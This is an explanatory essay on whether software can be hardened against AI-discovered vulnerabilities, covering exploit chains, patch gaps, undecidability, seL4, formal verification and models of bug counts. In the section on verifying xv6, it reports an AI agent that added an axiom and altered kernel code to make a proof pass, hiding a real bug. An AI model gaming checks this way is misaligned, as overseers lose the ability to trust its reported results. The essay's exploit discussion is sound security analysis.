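# Can software be hardened against AI-discovered vulnerabilities, or must defenders plan for the worst case?

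## The question and the terms it needs

Software security is the work of keeping computer programs from doing what their owners forbid. Its basic problem is the vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use to steal files, run their own code or crash the system. Large programs have always contained vulnerabilities. Finding the subtle ones used to take rare skill and weeks or months of work, which limited both attackers and defenders. In 2026, AI systems began to do much of this work in hours.

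Some defenders expect the AI systems that discover vulnerabilities to let them find and repair nearly every flaw that matters. Others think repair will never be complete, so whoever runs a hospital or a power grid should assume that an intruder will get in and prepare to keep operating. Hardening means making software harder to break into, whether by fixing flaws, removing features or changing the design. How far it can go depends a good deal on what people mean by "secure".

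### From a missing line to an installed fix

Imagine a web browser with a routine that draws photo galleries, written in C++, an old and fast language that requires programmers to manage memory by hand. To draw a picture, the routine first notes the picture's address in memory. Web pages can contain small programs called scripts, and on one page a script deletes the picture while the routine is drawing it. The browser releases that memory for other uses, but the routine still uses the old address and treats whatever is now there as a picture. The programmers left out one line of code that would have checked whether the picture still existed.

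Usually the browser just crashes. But an attacker who writes a hostile page can fill the released memory with chosen data before the routine uses it again and, with enough care, can run their own instructions on the visitor's computer. Some programming languages prevent programs from reading or writing memory they should not touch, a property called memory safety. Rust is the best known of these languages among browser makers. In ordinary Rust, the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, would reject the gallery mistake.

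Nobody notices the mistake, and the browser ships with it. For eleven years it is a latent vulnerability, meaning that it is present but unknown to the people who maintain the software. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists real flaws that had been in the code of its Firefox browser even longer, for 15 and 20 years.

The usual automatic search is fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes. Fuzzing misses the gallery flaw because the flaw appears only when a picture is deleted partway through drawing. A first-rate human researcher might spot it by reading the code, but might never get to that file. In this example, an AI agent finds it first. An agent is a language model that can run programs, look at the results and try again. This one reads the file, suspects that the check is missing, builds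 a web page that deletes a picture at the wrong moment, and opens the page in a copy of the browser fitted with a tool that reports memory misuse.

A page that makes the browser fail on demand confirms that a suspected bug is real. When Mozilla had earlier models read code without running it, false alarms were so common that the method was impractical at scale.

Human engineers then take over. They check whether anyone has already reported the flaw, then rate its severity. Mozilla rates a flaw "high" if ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a page, can trigger it. It bases the rating on the type of crash, without trying to build an attack. A high rating therefore doesn't show that an attacker could use the flaw to get into the browser. That requires an exploit, a working method of using a vulnerability, and many flaws never get one.

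A working exploit for the gallery flaw would not by itself give the attacker access to the visitor's files. Browsers use a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a compromised program can reach, to run the code that displays a website. To escape, the attacker needs another flaw, either in the sandbox or in the operating system. An exploit chain is a series of exploits used in sequence, each defeating one layer of defence.

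If an outsider found the flaw, the maintainers also have limited time before it is made public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May progress report by the AI company Anthropic, describes the industry's convention, under which the finder tells the maintainers privately and publishes after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix appears if that comes sooner.

An engineer now adds the missing line, colleagues review and test it, and the corrected code goes into the browser's public source repository. Anyone can compare the old version with the new one and work out what was wrong, while users are still running the old one. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to attackers and its installation on users' machines. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, studied 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs scripts. The median wait from public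 fix to release was 19 days, and an AI model wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour. They tested that component outside the full browser, so a real attacker would also have needed the rest of an exploit chain, but would typically have had most of the wait left to build it.

When the release goes out, the maker publishes a notice with a CVE, a public catalogue entry with its own identifier. Each user's browser downloads the update and installs it at the next restart. CVEs are a poor unit for counting flaws because one CVE can cover many bugs. In one Firefox release, for example, Mozilla grouped 316 bugs under three CVEs. Remediation is the whole process of checking, fixing, testing and installing. It is complete only when every machine has the fix, and some machines never get it.

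If a criminal had found the gallery flaw during the eleven years, it would have been a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers or researchers find before a fix exists. Once the fix is public, the same flaw becomes an N-day, which is dangerous only to people who have not installed the update. Most of what follows depends on which kind an attacker is using, because better searching helps against zero-days, while installing updates faster helps against N-days.

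### What "secure" can mean

In the strictest sense, a browser is secure only if it has no vulnerabilities. Fixing the gallery flaw does little to establish that, since one remaining flaw anywhere in the browser would make it insecure. A search that finds no more flaws doesn't establish it either. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, cites the security researcher Halvar Flake, who compared bug-hunting to fishing in a murky lake. When you stop catching fish, they may be gone, or you may have the wrong rod. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification, does not depend on searching, but it covers only what the specification includes.

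Working engineers have mostly used "secure" in a weaker sense, to mean that a system is too costly for a given attacker to break. This was Mozilla's stated aim for years. *The zero-days are numbered*, a Mozilla essay from April 2026, describes how the industry had quietly given up on eliminating exploits and tried to make them so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. A claim that a system is secure in this sense must specify the attacker, the budget and the date.

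In a recent test, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned Firefox fixes that had been published but not yet shipped into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, according to *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The same testers spent about $100,000 on Google's Chrome without producing a working attack, according to a Russian press report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Chrome in October 2026 was therefore probably secure against a thief with that model and $10,000, while Firefox was not. Neither result shows how many flaws either browser contains, and a better model could overturn the Chrome result within a month.

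Finally, a system can be breakable but with bounded harm, measured by what the intruder gets. Suppose a bank clerk visits the hostile page and the whole exploit chain works. If the clerk's computer can reach every server in the bank, the attacker can too. Segmentation divides the network so that control of one part does not give access to the others, which leaves the attacker with one computer and whatever the clerk was allowed to see. Containment means limiting how far an intruder can go and how much harm a breach can do. In worst-case planning, the bank also assumes that important defences, perhaps including the segmentation, will fail, and prepares to keep operating and recover.

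So the question in the title has no single answer. For a program as large as a browser, freedom from every vulnerability may be out of reach, and it would be hard to recognise if it came. Pricing out an attacker is certainly possible against some attackers for some time, and the argument is over whether AI pushes the price up or down. Bounded harm hardly depends on the number of flaws at all. A factory full of old machines that nobody can update may be secure in this sense, while an office with perfectly updated browsers and one big undivided network is not. (The barriers are themselves made of software, though, and have flaws of their own.)

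### Three positions

Mozilla makes the optimistic case that a program has a finite number of flaws and that defenders are finally gaining the means to find them all. Attackers used to have the edge because they could put months of expensive human work into finding one flaw that no machine would catch. That edge shrinks once machines can find the same flaws cheaply for everyone. Mozilla's engineers add that Firefox was built in modules so that people could reason about it, and that they have yet to see an AI model find a flaw that an elite human could not. They also acknowledge that AI-written code may outgrow human understanding and introduce flaws as fast as defenders remove them, which would weaken their argument.

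The opposing view is that complete hardening is impossible, so organisations must plan for failure. Saxe supplies much of the reasoning. Some programs break rules that nobody wrote into their code. For example, a hospital database might show nurse practitioners records that only certain doctors should see, with no trace of that restriction in the code. Modern programs also depend on other organisations' systems, whose code their makers cannot inspect. And many attackers break in without using a software flaw, by persuading someone to give up a password. Saxe still wants defenders to fix as many flaws as they can, because each repair makes attacks more expensive.

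A middle position is to harden what can be hardened and contain the rest. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay on security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, sorts systems by how easily their owners can check and patch them. Phones, browsers and major internet services can be patched quickly, but fridges, thermostats and industrial controllers often can't, so the essay recommends putting them behind a strict firewall, which filters network traffic. In large interconnected systems, each component should have only the access it needs, a rule called least privilege. The essay predicts that defenders will eventually come out ahead, possibly after a few years of constant hacks.

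These positions are closer than they sound. Mozilla has no plan to remove its sandboxes, and Saxe does not oppose patching. They disagree about how far defenders can rely on repairs, for example whether a bank may one day spend less on surviving breaches because its software has improved. The answer also depends on whose software it is. Mozilla writes Firefox and sends out its updates, while a hospital runs programs and devices from many other companies, some of which will never issue a fix. Even if Mozilla is right about Firefox, the hospital would still need a plan for the worst case.

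### What changed in 2026

Attackers used AI before this. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted in February that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI tools. But in hard attacks, AI systems mostly could not get from a suspected flaw to a working exploit. Software maintainers knew AI-generated bug reports chiefly as a nuisance, because they were plausible, usually wrong, and slow to rule out.

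On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that could find vulnerabilities and build exploits for them with little or no human help. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. They wrote that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this, and that the ability came with general improvement in coding and reasoning.

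Anthropic held the model back from general release and set up a programme to give defenders a head start. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), the launch page, names eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and extends access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. By Anthropic's count, the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities by May, and Anthropic said that the main difficulty was now checking and fixing flaws rather than finding them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an outside tally, supports this. It reports that about five months into the programme, Anthropic's public ledger listed fewer than one in a hundred of the company's own findings as fixed.

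Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) denies that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and criticizes Anthropic for asking for trust instead of publishing details. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no product to sell, measured an improvement in attacking ability. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model became the first to complete a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. However, no one was defending the simulated network, and taking over a network is a different skill from finding unknown flaws in source code, so AISI's result does not directly test the claim about finding flaws.

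The lead was short in any case. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same simulation, also in 3 of 10 attempts. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run without supervision. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, cites Anthropic's own comparison of how well models write exploits for a component of Chrome. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued that such releases are dangerous, but Epoch AI also finds a short gap, placing GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on computer-security tasks. A head start of that length can help a browser maker that ships updates every week or so, but it does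 little for the owner of a controller that gets one update a year.

### The evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on the dispute. Researchers can use mathematics to show what no checking method can do for all programs, and what a proof guarantees about one program, but not to determine how many flaws Firefox has left. They try to estimate that number with models of how discoveries slow down over time, but the estimates are only as reliable as the models' assumptions about the flaws nobody has found.

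In a controlled test, researchers give an AI system a target and a budget and record whether it succeeds. These tests are useful for comparing models, or for comparing how well AI finds vulnerabilities with how well it fixes them. They predict real attacks less well, because defenders may be watching the network and may remove the intruder.

Records from deployed software show what searches found after years of earlier testing, and whether a design change, such as a move to a memory-safe language, made a whole class of flaw rarer. Data on patching and attacks show whether users installed the fix and whether criminals used the flaw first, although these data omit attacks that nobody detected. Analysis of decisions under risk uses all these uncertain numbers to decide which flaw a defender with limited staff and money should fix first, and how much of those resources to reserve in case the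 fixes fail.

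## Mathematical limits on proving software secure

Some people who say that software can't be completely hardened mean this as a mathematical theorem. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that ensuring no path through a program leads to an exploitable state is equivalent to solving an undecidable problem, one that no algorithm, including AI, can answer correctly in every case. CSET bases this claim on the halting problem and Rice's theorem but doesn't work through them. The proofs are short, and readers need their details to see how far the claim applies.

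### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure, H, existed, someone could write a program D that reads the text of another program and uses H to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. D would then run forever if H outputs "stops", and stop if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D.

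Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to any property that depends only on which output a program gives for each input, and that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

The proof turns a checker for the property into a checker for halting. Let S be the property, and assume that a program that never produces output lacks S (if it has S, use the opposite property). Let A be a program that has S. To find out whether a program P stops on input x, we can build a program Q that, given any input y, runs P on x, discards the result, and then runs A on y. If P stops on x, Q behaves just like A and so has S. If P never stops on x, Q never produces output and so lacks S. A method for deciding S for every program could therefore decide whether any program stops on a given input, which Turing had proved impossible.

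No procedure can decide for every program whether it has an exploitable state, and a more intelligent AI would not change that. Rice's theorem doesn't show this directly, because two programs can give identical outputs while only one of them misuses memory, but the construction used to prove the theorem still works. Given any program P and input x, we can write a program Q that runs P on x inside a simulation that cannot affect anything outside it, and then emails the user's passwords to a stranger. Q does harm exactly when P stops on x, and no procedure can decide for every P and x whether P stops.

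Finding harm is easier than ruling it out. If a program can reach a harmful state, a search that tries more and more inputs, running each for longer and longer, will eventually find it. No similar search can confirm the safety of every safe program. If one could, running both searches side by side would decide whether any given program is safe, which no algorithm can do. Any trustworthy system of proof therefore leaves some safe programs without a proof of their safety.

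### What the theorem leaves open

An engineer needs to check only one program, not every possible program, and can change that program. A checker that returns either "safe" or "don't know" contradicts no theorem, provided that "safe" is always right. If it returns "don't know", the engineer can rewrite the code until the checker accepts it. Compilers for memory-safe languages already work this way, and they reject some harmless programs as a result. The impossibility proof uses contrived programs like Q, whose safety depends on whether some arbitrary calculation ever ends, and engineers have little reason to write a browser that way.

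Turing's result also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle a checker could follow a program through all of them and reach a definite answer. This is impractical because a computer with only 256 kilobytes of memory has 2^2,097,152 possible memory states, a number with more than 630,000 digits. For real machines, then, the only obstacle is the amount of computation required, and the practical question is whether anyone can reason about all those states without visiting each one.

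### How formal verification works

Formal verification has three steps. The first is to write a specification, a statement in a logical language of what the program must do. One example comes from lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents built and verified on their own. An April 2026 blog post, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, reproduces one of its main theorems, which is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

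The next part is the implementation, the code that will run. The last part is the proof, a chain of logical steps showing that the code meets the specification for every permitted input, including inputs nobody has tried. A program called a proof assistant checks each step. The main ones here are Isabelle, Rocq and Lean. Because the proof assistant checks the proof, nobody has to trust whoever wrote it, whether a person or an AI agent.

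People do still have to read the specification. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the theorem above perfectly while compressing nothing. (lean-zip's proofs also cover the compression format itself.)

### seL4

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has full control of the hardware and keeps programs out of each other's memory. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers moved everything they could out of the kernel, including file systems, networking and device drivers. Klein (2009) describes the original proof.

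The team wrote three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract specifies only what each operation must achieve. A more detailed one, derived from a working prototype, includes the data structures and algorithms. The third is 8,700 lines of C. The team then proved that the C code refines the detailed description and that the detailed description refines the abstract one, so the C code can do nothing that the abstract description forbids.

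To prove refinement, the team defined a relation R between states σ of the abstract description and states s of the more concrete one. Roughly, R(σ, s) means that s correctly represents σ in memory. The team had to show that whenever R(σ, s) holds and the concrete system can move from s to s′, the abstract one can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds. If the two start out matched, they then stay matched after any number of steps.

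Most of the work went into invariants, facts that are true before and after every operation. The team proved more than 150 of them. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. An invariant like that would have ruled out the gallery flaw, in which the browser kept using the address of a deleted picture.

The proof also covers hostile programs running on the kernel. It shows that the kernel behaves as specified whatever changes those programs make to the memory they are allowed to access. Because this doesn't require predicting what the programs will do, a system that runs other people's code can be provably safe despite the halting problem.

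Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, while its 200,000-line proof took about 20. Of those 20, 11 were specific to seL4, and most of the rest went into general tools. Ordinary use had already revealed 16 defects in the C code, and verification found another 144. Later proofs showed that the compiled machine code matches the C, and that a correctly configured seL4 stops one program from altering another's data, blocking its resources or reading its secrets. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the combined length of the proofs at well over a million lines.

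The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years nobody has found a functional error in the verified code. The project is assessing its own product, but it also reports defects in unverified versions of the kernel, such as those for several processor cores, and in every kind of code that the proofs leave out. The lack of known errors in the verified code is therefore probably not due to a lack of searching. According to Heiser, the US military research agency DARPA also invited hackers at the 2021 DEF CON conference to take over a drone that ran on seL4, and none succeeded.

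seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists code that the proofs assume is correct, with about 340 lines of hand-written assembly on ARM processors and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as modelled and that devices able to write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel. A verified kernel does not make the programs running on it correct. If a mail program running on seL4 has a vulnerability, the kernel can keep an attacker who exploits it out of other programs but cannot protect the mail.

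### Weird machines

A memory error often lets an attacker do far more than crash the program. Thomas Dullien explains why in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. (Dullien also publishes as Halvar Flake, the researcher who compared bug-hunting to fishing.) Any program is an attempt to make a general-purpose computer behave like a simpler machine the programmer has in mind. Normally the contents of memory correspond to a state of that simpler machine, or to a step between two such states. A bug or a hardware fault can put the memory into a state that corresponds to neither, which Dullien calls a weird state.

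The program keeps applying its usual operations to data they were never meant for. Each input from the attacker now acts as an instruction to an accidental computer, called the weird machine. Dullien defines an exploit as a program for the weird machine that breaks one of the intended machine's security properties. A more complex target tends to give the attacker a richer set of instructions, and nobody knows in advance what those instructions can do. Dullien cites several bugs that much of the field had dismissed as unexploitable until somebody exploited them.

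However, some programs give an attacker nothing to exploit. Dullien's example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 passwords, each with a secret, and releases a secret only to someone who sends the matching password. Passwords are 32-bit numbers, so there are about 4.3 billion possibilities, and an attacker should not be able to do better than guess. Dullien writes the server in two ways, then assumes an unusually powerful attacker who can pause the program at any moment and flip one bit of its main memory.

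One version keeps its entries in a linked list, where each entry holds the address of the next. The attacker stores three entries and waits for the victim to store a secret. To arrange the memory, the attacker then retrieves two of their own entries and stores new ones in their place. Next, they flip a bit so that one address points one cell too far, and the program reads a stored secret as if it were a password. When the attacker "retrieves" this misaligned entry, the program frees the cells and overwrites the victim's password with the number 12, an address the attacker can predict. The attacker sends 12 as the password and receives the victim's secret.

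The other version keeps its entries in a plain table and searches it from the top each time, which is slower. Dullien proves that the bit flip gives the attacker no more than they could have got by sending at most 10,000 extra messages, an advantage of roughly two chances in a million. The proof was done by hand and leaves the reader to confirm two supporting lemmas by inspecting the code, so it is less certain than seL4's. But it shows that a designer can sometimes make a program safe even against a fault that has already happened. Rice's theorem deals only with inputs and outputs, so it doesn't cover the difference between the two versions, which are meant to give the same answers to the same messages.

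### Flaws in verified software

Formally verified software can still contain bugs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes 16 bugs found by reviewing and testing three verified programs for coordinating several computers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Some of the bugs could crash servers. Faria's mailing-list post *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) quotes the paper as saying that the bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools, and the thin layer of unverified code that connects each program to the operating system. The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols. MIT's lecture notes on the paper, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, add that a specification can guarantee too much as well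 as too little. For example, it may be unclear whether the system guarantees to carry out each request at most once.

AI-assisted searches in 2026 have found much the same pattern. The lean-zip post describes an attack on the program by a Claude agent, with the theorems and documentation removed so that the agent would not know the program was verified. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and made 105 million attempts. They found no memory errors in the verified code, and two bugs outside it. One was in the part that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. A 156-byte file labelled as containing several exabytes of data made the program run out of memory and crash. The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code underneath every Lean program, where an oversized request made a calculation wrap round to a small number. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes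 and tried to read far more into them. This bug affected every version of Lean up to then.

Proof checkers also have bugs. A *soundness* bug lets a checker accept a proof of something false, and the Lean team fixed two within a week. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean (2026) release notes of 22 July. Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The disproof was made with AI assistance, according to a Lean postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The Lean team pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report that isolated the bug.

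In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used the same bug to prove that 0 = 1, and warned that anyone relying on Lean for security-critical proofs should recheck them. Nanoda, a separately written checker, had also accepted the false disproof. According to the Lean (2026) release notes of 28 July, nanoda did not share Lean's bug, but Kumar had exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. A second checker therefore still helps, but a determined forger can exploit a separate bug in each.

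In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another false proof that Lean marked as correct. The security firm had used GPT-5.6 to find the bug behind it, which was in a function that cuts up strings of text, outside the core that checks proofs.

An honest proof is unlikely to run into bugs like these by accident. The two July bugs required hostile code to run inside Lean itself, and Brossard names no deployed product that relied on a false proof. The worry is about proofs that AI agents write under pressure to finish. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, expects more such cases, because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels", as Brossard quotes. (A kernel here is the core of a proof checker, not of an operating system.)

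### Hardware and people

Even a perfect proof applies only to a model of a computer. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Heiser concedes that "all bets are off" for seL4 under such an attack. The model also leaves out time, so seL4's proof that secrets don't leak covers everything the kernel stores but not timing channels, in which one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take. Researchers can add detail to the model, and some are working on timing now, but someone always has to check by means other than proof that the model matches the chip.

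Specifications can similarly omit an organisation's rules. In Saxe's hospital database example, a proof would catch the improper access only if someone had thought to include the restriction in the specification.

People can also give secrets away. Dullien's server guarantees that nobody gets a secret without its password. If a caller pretending to be from the IT department persuades a clerk to read out the password, the caller can get the secret without breaking the guarantee.

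### What AI has done to the cost

For most of seL4's history, the main practical argument against verification was its price. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) gives the best measurement of how much AI has changed that price. The two MIT researchers used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating-system kernel that MIT uses for teaching. They started with only an idea and finished in 102 days. They spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions and also rented several cloud machines.

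| | seL4, original proof (2009) | xv6 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | about 20 person-years, including tools | two researchers for 102 days |
| Processor cores | one | eight |
| Start-up code | assumed correct | proved |
| Every system call finishes | proved | not proved |
| No leaks between programs | proved later, except through timing | not proved |

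If both researchers worked every day, the xv6 proof took a little over half a person-year. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, that is about $17 per line of code, including the subscriptions but not the cloud machines. At the same rate, seL4 cost about $460 per line. Some of the drop comes from 17 years of progress in proof tools, and the two proofs cover different things, but those differences alone can't explain a drop of more than twentyfold.

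Nobody had designed xv6 with verification in mind, and the proof exposed 11 bugs in it, ten in the kernel and one in a search program. One bug let a user crash the kernel by creating so many links to a file that a counter overflowed. The researchers also found an error in the official model of the RISC-V processor, so the assumptions under a proof need testing too.

The researchers typed 6,058 prompts, about 160,000 words, to guide the agents, and found them bad at inventing the abstractions that keep a proof manageable. One agent that could not prove a function correct changed the kernel's code and added a new axiom, which hid a real bug that the agent had not noticed. Late in the project, the researchers learned that their theorem about surviving a power cut was empty because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded this assumption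 in a long design document that they had not read to the end. A proof assistant can reject an invalid proof, but it can't check whether the theorem states what the researchers intended.

Companies are also verifying small, critical parts of products. Lean (2026) reports that Amazon has deployed a verified component that adds random noise to data to protect privacy, and that Microsoft is rewriting its main cryptographic library in Rust and verifying the code as its engineers wrote it. In August, Runtime Verification's *Correctness Is Not Optional* announced a proof about part of Android's Binder driver, which is on three billion devices. The proof covers the part that interprets data that may come from attackers.

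### Verifying a browser or an operating system

Heiser puts mainstream operating systems at tens of millions of lines, and the big browsers are similar in size. A system of 20 million lines would be about 3,000 times the size of xv6. If effort and spending grew in proportion to size, verifying it would take about 1,700 person-years and $9 million in subscriptions, or roughly $350 million in all. The proof would be nearly five billion lines long. Checking the xv6 proof takes 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, so checking this one would take the same machine about 170 days, though many machines could share the work.

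A large technology company could pay that much, but the cost probably grows faster than the code. According to Heiser, verification effort grows with the square of the size of the specification. If the specification grows in proportion to the code, a system 3,000 times as large takes nine million times the effort, or about five million person-years. Splitting the system into modules helps, because under the square law, dividing it into k equal, independent parts cuts the total effort by a factor of k. Dividing it into 3,000 parts the size of xv6 would bring the estimate back down to 1,700 person-years. But real modules depend on each other, and describing how they connect adds to the specification. The true figure therefore lies somewhere between these two estimates, depending mostly on how independent the modules can be made. Better agents would lower both estimates, especially if they learned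 to design the abstractions that the MIT researchers had to supply.

Browsers also change constantly, so a browser's maker would have to repair proofs every day. When the researchers updated xv6, the agents typically needed 35 minutes to repair the proofs, but one update that added a check to the code took 12 hours.

No one has a complete specification of a browser. The final theorem about xv6 covers what appears on the screen when someone types a handful of commands, and it already depends on 4,627 lines of definitions and a processor model of about 21,000 lines. A browser would need equivalent definitions for all of the web's standards and for the many departures from them that websites rely on.

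A narrower theorem would take much less work to prove and would still be useful. Someone could leave most of the browser unverified and prove only that no web page can escape the sandbox. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, already takes this approach with device drivers. It can run an unmodified Linux driver inside a virtual machine, an isolated software imitation of a computer, so that a compromised driver cannot take over the rest of the system. Its designers have also rewritten some drivers from scratch. Their driver for one network chip has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in the Linux driver for the same chip. Replacing large components with small ones and verifying the barriers between them looks more promising than proving today's browsers correct line by line, though it requires redesigning the software first.

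### Which impossibility claim survives

CSET's claim is correct about a checker that must work for all programs, but some individual programs can still be proved secure, and seL4 is an example. But no proof can secure a whole organisation such as a hospital, because every proof rests on assumptions about chips and specifications that somebody has to check in other ways, and because staff can be tricked.

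Cost also limits how much software can be proved secure, though this limit may not last. As of late 2026, nobody has verified a complete browser or mainstream operating system, and the lowest plausible estimate for doing so is in the hundreds of millions of dollars. That estimate would have been many times higher before AI agents could write proofs. For now, defenders can afford proofs for kernels, cryptographic libraries and other small components that everything else depends on. They still have to search for flaws in the tens of millions of lines outside those components, and how safe that code can become depends on whether the flaws run out.

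## Models of whether vulnerabilities run out

Mozilla is optimistic because, it argues, "the defects are finite". A browser contains a limited amount of code, so a limited number of fixes would correct every mistake in it. Mozilla expects AI to find all the defects cheaply, which would erode attackers' long-standing advantage.

By contrast, Spring (2023) argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that the supply of vulnerabilities is effectively unlimited, and therefore favours distributing patches quickly and building systems that can withstand attacks. The argument starts from the halting problem and Rice's theorem, but these results don't rule out that a particular program could have only three flaws, even if nobody can prove there isn't a fourth.

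The two sides are partly counting different things. One missing check may let an attacker put a program into countless bad states, and adding that check removes them all. The number of fixes can therefore be finite even when the number of bad states is not. Spring also defines a vulnerability as a breach of somebody's security policy, and policies vary. For example, a server that looks up web addresses for anyone on the internet is vulnerable unless its owner meant it to be public. Changing a policy or setting can therefore create a vulnerability without any change to the code.

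Even if Mozilla is right that the number is finite, it may be very large.

### Anderson's million bugs

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson supposes that Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and that a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. In his example, Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

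There are a million bugs, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of turning up in Paddy's 1,000 hours, so he can expect to find one. Brian has 10,000 times as many hours and finds about 10,000 bugs, or 1%. The chance that he has already found Paddy's bug is therefore about 1%. (Anderson prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, ten times too high for the hours he gives. The corrected figures strengthen his point.) After ten years, Brian has still found less than a tenth of the bugs, while Paddy has found about ten, most of them unknown to Brian.

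To see what more searching would do, let N be the number of bugs and M the average number of hours needed to find a particular one. If searchers come across bugs at random, a bug escapes T hours of searching with probability exp(−T/M). Suppose the defender searches for Td hours and fixes everything found, and then the attacker searches for Ta hours. The attacker can expect to find

N · exp(−Td/M) · (1 − exp(−Ta/M))

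bugs. The first two terms give the number the defender missed, and the last gives the share of those that the attacker finds.

With 10 billion hours of searching, Brian would leave only about 45 of the million bugs. That much searching is roughly five million years of full-time work for one person, so only machines could do it. An attacker with 10 million hours would then expect to find about 0.5 bugs, and one with a billion hours about 29. Every further tenfold cut in the remaining bugs would take Brian another 2.3 billion hours.

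Breaking into a browser usually takes a bug in each of two layers. If each layer had 45 bugs left and an attacker spent 10 million hours searching each layer, the chance of finding at least one bug in each would be about 13%.

AI helps attackers too. In the table below, Paddy still has 1,000 hours and Brian 10 million, but each hour is more productive by the same factor for both.

| Speed-up for both sides | Bugs left after Brian's search | Bugs Paddy expects to find |
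|---|---|---|
| None | 990,000 | 1 |
| 10 times | 905,000 | 9 |
| 100 times | 368,000 | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 45 | 0.05 |

The speed-up helps Paddy at first, because Brian still misses most of the bugs. The advantage shifts to Brian once he can search long enough to find nearly all of them. This result puts Mozilla's argument in numbers and fits the prediction on Bruce Schneier's blog that defenders will come out ahead after a few years of constant hacks. The shift depends on Brian searching first and on every fix reaching every machine.

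Anderson considered three ways the defender might overcome this disadvantage. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, but then Paddy needs a hundred helpers, which is still far less help than Brian needs. A single change, such as a new compiler, might remove half the serious bugs. Or designers could make the security-critical part small enough to search completely, much as seL4's designers later did. A new compiler or a smaller critical part reduces N, so the defender gains without spending more time searching.

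### New code

Anderson's pool of bugs only shrinks, but Mozilla ships new code all the time. Let U be the number of latent vulnerabilities, η the number that programmers add each year, and λ the rate at which searchers find each one. Then

dU/dt = η − λU.

The pool stops changing when searchers find flaws as fast as programmers add them, which happens at U = η/λ. Faster searching shrinks the pool but can't empty it while programmers keep adding flaws. At this equilibrium, searchers find λ · η/λ = η flaws a year, so the long-run number of reports a year depends only on how many flaws programmers add, however good the search is.

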